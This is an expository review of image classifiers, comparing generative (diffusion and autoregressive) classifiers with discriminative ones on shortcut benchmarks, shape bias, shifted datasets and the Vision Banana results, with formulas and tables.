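Before using synthetic accuracy to estimate real accuracy, a developer should measure both for a range of classifiers and check the predictions on classifiers left out of the fit. The classifiers left out should include the kind under test, since GenSyn10's errors were much larger for one group of classifiers than for another. The photographs should come from the setting where the classifier will be used, because a good fit on CIFAR-10 is little help in estimating accuracy for a warehouse camera.

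For a test of one property, the comparison should use the same objects with and without the change, in both synthetic images and photographs. The quantity to check is

error in the measured effect = (drop in synthetic accuracy) − (drop in real accuracy).

The developer should recreate a random sample of scenes, including ones the classifier got right, and report agreement separately for successes and failures. If agreement is around 85%, about 200 matched pairs give a 95% interval of roughly ±5 points. Testing every pose and background would take far more photographs. The agreement rate applies only to the kinds of object and change in the sample, so agreement on mugs and bowls would not validate a test on hammers.

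## Generative models used as classifiers

Researchers can also use an image generator itself to label photographs. Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn to output a label when given an image. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, and labels a photograph with the class that makes that photograph most probable. Some discriminative classifiers miss cows that are not on grass, but text-to-image models can draw a cow on a beach. A generative classifier's accuracy might therefore be better evidence that it recognises the object, though experiments only partly support this.

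### Labelling a photograph by removing noise

Let p(x | y) be the probability that a model of class y gives to an image x, and p(y) the share of images that belong to the class. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability of each class given the image:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′),

where the sum runs over every class y′. If all classes are equally common, the best answer is the class with the highest p(x | y).

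A diffusion model does not report p(x | y), but researchers can estimate it from how well the model removes noise:

1. Choose a noise level t and some random noise ε, and mix the noise into the photograph: x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε. The number a_t is close to 1 for weak noise and close to 0 for strong noise.
2. Have the network predict the noise in x_t once for each class, giving it the class name each time. Call the prediction ε̂(x_t, y).
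3. Compute the squared error ‖ε̂(x_t, y) − ε‖² for each class.
4. Repeat with other noise and other levels, average the errors for each class, and choose the class with the lowest average.

The method works because the right class name helps the network tell the picture from the noise. Apart from scaling and a constant that is the same for every class,

log p(x | y) ≈ −(average of ‖ε̂(x_t, y) − ε‖²).

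If the average error is 0.130 for "dog" and 0.134 for "wolf", the classifier answers "dog". *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) prints the formula for this choice without the minus sign. As printed, it would select the class with the largest error, but the paper's procedure selects the class with the smallest.

Classifying images with a diffusion model is very slow. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) tested a diffusion classifier on 100 ImageNet classes in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*. Labelling one picture took more than 3,600 passes through the network and about 100,000 times as much computation as a ResNet-50 needs.

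### When shape and background disagree

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common. The bird's shape agrees with the label in 98% of images and the background in 95%, and within each class the two cues are wrong independently of each other. A photograph shows a duck-shaped bird in a forest. If it is a waterbird, the shape is right and the background is misleading, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. If it is a landbird, the shape is misleading and the background is right, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. The odds that it is a waterbird are therefore 49 to 19, a probability of about 72%.

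An ideal discriminative classifier would give the same answer without modelling birds or forests. The two cues conflict in 6.8% of images, and the label matches the shape in 49 out of every 68 of these. The classifier could learn that proportion directly from enough examples. Bayes' rule therefore gives generative classifiers no advantage, so any advantage must come from what training makes each kind of model learn.

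The rule also doesn't favour objects over backgrounds. If shape agreed with the label only 90% of the time, the odds would be 95 to 45 in favour of the background, and an ideal classifier of either kind would call the bird a landbird.

A generative classifier can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it treats the left and right halves of the forest as separate cues, each 95% reliable, although they always agree. If shape is again 98% reliable, the odds for "landbird" become 19 × 19 = 361 to 49, and the classifier wrongly answers "landbird" with 88% confidence. This is a real risk for a model that has to account for every pixel, because background often fills much of a photograph.

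It would be hard to tell from ordinary accuracy which cue a classifier uses. In this example, a classifier that follows shape alone scores 98%, and one that follows the background alone scores 95%. On the images with misleading backgrounds, they score 98% and 0%. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and give the accuracy for the group where the classifier does worst.

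### Five tests with misleading cues

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on five benchmarks. Waterbirds contains images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most of the training birds have the matching background. CelebA tests whether a classifier can tell if a person is blond, and its training photographs include very few blond men. Camelyon17 tests tumour detection on tissue slides from a hospital not represented in the training data. FMoW tests the classification of satellite images from a different period than the training images, and groups the images by region of the world. CivilComments tests the classification of online comments as toxic or not.

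They trained a diffusion model on each image dataset and compared it with ResNets trained from scratch. For comments, they used language models. The "hard cases" in the table are slides from the new hospital for Camelyon17 and the worst group for the other four datasets. The "best remedy" is the best of three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. None of the methods used information about the shortcuts.

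| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy, discriminative (%) | Ordinary accuracy, generative (%) | Hard cases, discriminative (%) | Hard cases, best remedy (%) | Hard cases, generative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

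The generative classifier always did best on the hard cases. The largest gain was on Waterbirds, where the discriminative network classified only 32.2% of its worst group correctly. Random guessing between two classes would get about 50% right, so the network was mostly relying on the background in that group.

The other gains are less impressive. On CelebA, the generative classifier beat ordinary training by 19 points but the best remedy by only half a point. That remedy, which shows the network equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, also had higher ordinary accuracy (94.1%). On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy. The Camelyon17 result is hard to interpret because networks that do equally well on familiar hospitals can score very differently on a new hospital's slides, as Miller and colleagues found.

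The image models also differed in size and in their use of pretrained components. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ResNets did not improve the Waterbirds result. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by a network that others had already trained on a large image collection. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy on the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. The generative classifier would still have led on Waterbirds by almost 30 points, but more than a third of its original lead depended on the pretrained network.

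Generative classifiers showed effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on the hard cases than their ordinary accuracy predicts, on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they showed the same relationship between ordinary and hard-case accuracy as the discriminative networks, but scored higher on both. The most striking result in the table therefore came from a model that was also more accurate on ordinary images.

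### What each kind of training rewards

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much a model can still learn after it has found a shortcut. Discriminative training adjusts a network in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and the correct answer. Once a network assigns 99.9% probability to "waterbird" because of the water, that gap is 0.001, and the network learns almost nothing more about beaks or feet from the image. A diffusion model has to predict the noise over the whole picture, including the bird, so it keeps learning from images in which the background is enough to identify the class.

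A test on CivilComments measured how strongly each training example pushed the model to change. In the discriminative model, the push from comments that fitted the shortcut soon fell almost to zero. In the generative model, it stayed about as strong as the push from comments that did not fit the shortcut.

Researchers also tested whether generative classifiers do better because learning to predict the input gives any model better features. They trained a discriminative language model to predict the text of each comment as well as its label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same design and size. Predicting the text helped only when the model did so separately for each class and used those predictions to choose the label. This is good evidence against this explanation, but it comes from text and may not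 hold for images.

A simpler experiment shows when to expect an advantage. Li and colleagues made artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. Their generative method, linear discriminant analysis, describes each class as a cloud of points with its own mean μ and a shared spread Σ. It then weights the features by

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

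so a feature that varies little within a class gets a large weight. This method almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression, a discriminative method, relied on it until it had seen thousands. When the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method became the worse of the two on both ordinary and hard cases.

Generative classifiers seem to rely most on the features that appear most consistently with a label. That helps if a bird's shape is more consistent than its surroundings. It could hurt recognition of objects such as chairs, which look very different from each other but nearly always stand on a floor.

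### Shape bias and the effect of noise

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used three text-to-image models, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, as classifiers without further training. The first two are diffusion models, while Parti builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Jaini and colleagues measured the models' shape bias on the standard images with conflicting shape and texture, and their accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

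| Classifier | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 |
| Parti | 92 | 58 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87 | 80 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80 | 55 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57 | 71 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training | 57 | 57 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78 | 43 |

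People average 96% on the same shape-bias test, so the three generative classifiers are in the human range. The last two rows show that much of this shape bias can arise without a generative model. Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs to which they had added the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides outlines, so a network given noisy images has to depend on outlines.

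The noisy test images also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on altered pictures from 56% to 43%. Similarly, using one prompt instead of 80 gave CLIP a higher shape bias but lowered its accuracy by 16 points. These results are further evidence that a high shape bias is not the same as good recognition.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti does not learn by removing noise and still reached 92%. Training data and resolution may also contribute. Imagen, for example, classified pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes a good deal of texture. The three models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't separate these causes.

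The generative classifiers also made somewhat more human mistakes. Error consistency measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures more often than chance would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two observers who are each right on 80% of pictures would agree by chance on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agreed on 78%, κ would be (0.78 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. Imagen's average κ with people was also about 0.31, compared with 0.28 for CLIP with 80 prompts and 0.21 for ResNet-50. Two people typically reach about 0.39.

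A cleaner experiment changes only the training goal. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used a type of network that can learn to predict labels, to model images, or to do both at once. The two goals add up to modelling images and labels together:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

The researchers trained 11 versions with different weights on the two training goals and compared them with people on six kinds of test, including shape bias, errors on distorted pictures, and which parts of a picture matter. The most human-like version always combined both goals, often with about equal weights. This suggests that learning to model images makes a network's use of cues more human, but only in combination with learning the labels. The researchers also cite Wolff and colleagues, who partly reproduced the shape bias of generative models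 by blurring the images given to discriminative ones.

### Shifted photographs without an advantage

Chen and colleagues tested whether the robustness reported for diffusion classifiers extends to another kind of generative model. A visual autoregressive (VAR) model converts an image into a series of token maps r₁, r₂ and so on, from coarse to fine, and predicts each map from the coarser ones. This gives the probability of an image directly:

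log p(x | y) = Σ log p(r_k | r₁, …, r_{k−1}, y).

The basic version correctly labelled 83.3% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. However, a change too small to see could alter 69% of an image's tokens and therefore its estimated probability. Chen and colleagues averaged over several slightly altered copies of each image and trained the model further to distinguish between classes, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. The table compares this improved version with a diffusion classifier and two discriminative networks, all trained on ImageNet.

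| Classifier | ImageNet-100 (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketches (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| VAR classifier | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |

Both generative classifiers did worse than both discriminative ones on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The generative classifiers beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but that set consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ViT-B/16 did better still. The diffusion classifier's one good result was on sketches, where it beat ResNet-50 by 8 points. Its lead over ViT-B/16 there is too small to mean much, since each shifted set had only ten pictures per class and each score has a margin of error of about 3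 points either way.

The VAR classifier did not have the same success with sketches. Chen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model's robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from being generative. This fits the ResNet-50 experiment with added noise, though one VAR model and one diffusion model are a small sample. Their results don't contradict those on Waterbirds, because Waterbirds has one strong shortcut that reverses in the hard cases, while ObjectNet changes pose, viewpoint and setting together.

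A VAR classifier does offer a direct way to see which parts of a picture support its answer. For each token, one can compare its probability given the class with its probability given no class:

log [ p(token | earlier maps, y) / p(token | earlier maps) ].

High values mark the regions that count in favour of the label. In one example, Chen and colleagues used the difference between two such maps to show why the model called a bird a little blue heron rather than a goose. By standard measures, these maps explained the improved classifier about as well as general-purpose methods that also work on discriminative networks. So the maps are convenient, but they do not make it much easier to see what a generative classifier relies on than what a discriminative one does.

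### Backgrounds and large objects

Some generative classifiers depend on backgrounds more than discriminative models do. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder, so differences in text encoding could not explain the results. The diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP on pictures from 20 classes with replaced or recoloured backgrounds.

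The diffusion classifier was also more easily misled by large objects. In one test, each picture showed several objects, one noticeably larger than the others, and the model had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. It did much worse when the changed object was a small one. Its score adds up errors over the whole image, so a mistake about a small object contributes little to the total. This may also explain its trouble with backgrounds, which often fill more of a picture than the object does.

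The diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at connecting properties with the right object. When classifying the colour of one fruit in a picture of two, it chose the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. But it chose the correct colour only 21% of the time, compared with 11% for OpenCLIP, and it was less accurate than OpenCLIP when a fruit was shown alone (78% against 96%).

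These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose diffusion models relied less on backgrounds. But Li and colleagues trained a new model on each benchmark's own classes, while Fathi and colleagues used a general text-to-image model with written prompts. It is unclear which difference matters most. Either way, the fact that a classifier is generative does not show that it recognises objects by their own features. It should be tested with changed backgrounds and conflicting cues, like any other classifier.

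### Drawing an object and recognising it

A model can classify well even if it draws badly. One of the diffusion models that Li and colleagues trained on CelebA reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. They also give a short argument for why this is possible. Take any generative classifier p(x | y) and mix it with some unrelated distribution q(x) that is the same for every class:

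p̃(x | y) = λ p(x | y) + (1 − λ) q(x).

The added term does not depend on y, so each image's most probable class stays the same. If λ is 0.01 and q produces random noise, 99% of the model's samples are noise, but its classification accuracy is unchanged.

A capable image generator can also make a poor classifier. Jaini and colleagues tested one, Muse, by having it redraw each picture under every class name and choosing the class whose redrawing was closest to the original. Its accuracy was close to chance, even on undistorted pictures. When Muse could not draw a convincing version for a wrong class, it left the picture nearly unchanged, so the wrong class looked like the best match. They note that another method might work better. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with MeanFlow, which generates images in very few steps. It labelled 50.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 86.3% for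 an older diffusion model given the same number of noise samples.

Generative models sometimes struggle both to recognise and to generate the same kind of image. The three models that Jaini and colleagues tested were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog on request.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that AI models can produce expert work without the level of understanding that people usually need to produce it. For images, the researchers had Midjourney draw pictures from captions. They then gave CLIP and OpenCLIP models a caption with two pictures, one correct and one a failed attempt at the same caption. The largest OpenCLIP model chose the correct picture 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the source of the captions, while people did so 86% to 100% of the time. The models were almost always right when the wrong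 picture came from a different caption.

In another test, models answered questions about pictures generated by Midjourney. The largest BLIP-2 model was right on 85% to 91% of questions, and people were right on 96% to 98%.

These results show that image-understanding models of 2023 were less reliable than people. They don't show that Midjourney failed to understand its own pictures, because the researchers did not test Midjourney's understanding. The study's language experiments are more relevant to its thesis, since GPT-4 both wrote the texts and answered the questions. In the image experiments, the researchers also assumed that Midjourney draws better than people, without measuring how well people draw.

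### Vision Banana and its open versions

Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026). They trained the image generator Nano Banana Pro further on its original training data mixed with a small amount of data for vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, produces its answers as pictures. When asked to mark a skateboard in yellow, it outputs an image with the skateboard's area in yellow, which a program can compare with the correct outline.

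The tests measured three abilities: marking objects or regions (segmentation), estimating the distance to each point, and estimating which way each surface faces. Vision Banana matched or beat specialised systems on many of these tests when neither had trained on the benchmark's own images. Its training for distance used only rendered scenes, yet it did well on photographs. Averaged over six datasets, it judged 88.2% of points to within about 25% of the true distance, compared with 82.3% for the specialised model UniK3D. People who compared its pictures with Nano Banana Pro's preferred each about half the time, so it had not lost its ability to generate images.

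Gabeur and colleagues did not test ordinary classification. Their closest test was Cityscapes, in which the model assigns every part of a street photograph to one of 19 classes, such as road or person. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes. Vision Banana scored 69.9%, ahead of Meta's SAM 3 at 65.2%, but a system trained on Cityscapes itself reached 84.2%. Vision Banana's score is evidence of recognition, because a model can't label the people in a street correctly without distinguishing them from everything else.

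Another test, SA-Co/Gold, is much weaker evidence. A system has to decide whether a named object is in the picture and, if so, mark every example of it. The final score is roughly the product of the scores for these two steps.

| System | Presence score (0 to 1) | Marking score (0 to 100) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 | 21.3 |
| Vision Banana with Gemini | 0.84 | 56.0 | 47.5 |
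| SAM 3, trained on this kind of data | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a multimodal language model, and not Vision Banana, decided whether the object was present. That decision is the more relevant half of the test for whether a generator recognises objects. With Gemini's presence score of 0.84, DINO-X would have scored about 46, almost as much as Vision Banana. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that other systems would also benefit from such help.

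They argue that because the extra training was light, the generator must already have contained most of what it needed. That is plausible, but other vision models had labelled the web images used for this training, so some of the knowledge may have come from them. The paper also does not compare the generator with a similar network trained on the same pictures without learning to generate them. As with linear probing, good results after further training are evidence only of useful features.

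The thesis of *The Generative AI Paradox* and the results for Vision Banana are therefore compatible, because a generator can have excellent features for perception and still need training, or another model, to turn them into correct answers.

In November 2026, two groups published open versions of the system. In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) adapt open image generators with public datasets and study how the choice of data and output format affects the results. A separate project with the same name, *Open Vision Banana* (2026), trained a small add-on to an open image-editing model and did not match Google's results. The model's distance maps had nearly the right geometry but no reliable absolute scale, and training for segmentation interfered with training for distance. Google's results may have depended on Nano Banana Pro in particular, or the open model may just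 have been weaker or the add-on too small.

The project also found that the training loss did not distinguish good versions of the model from bad ones. But for the CelebA diffusion models, lower loss on held-out images was associated with higher classification accuracy. A developer who adapts a generator for perception can't assume that lower held-out loss will mean higher accuracy.
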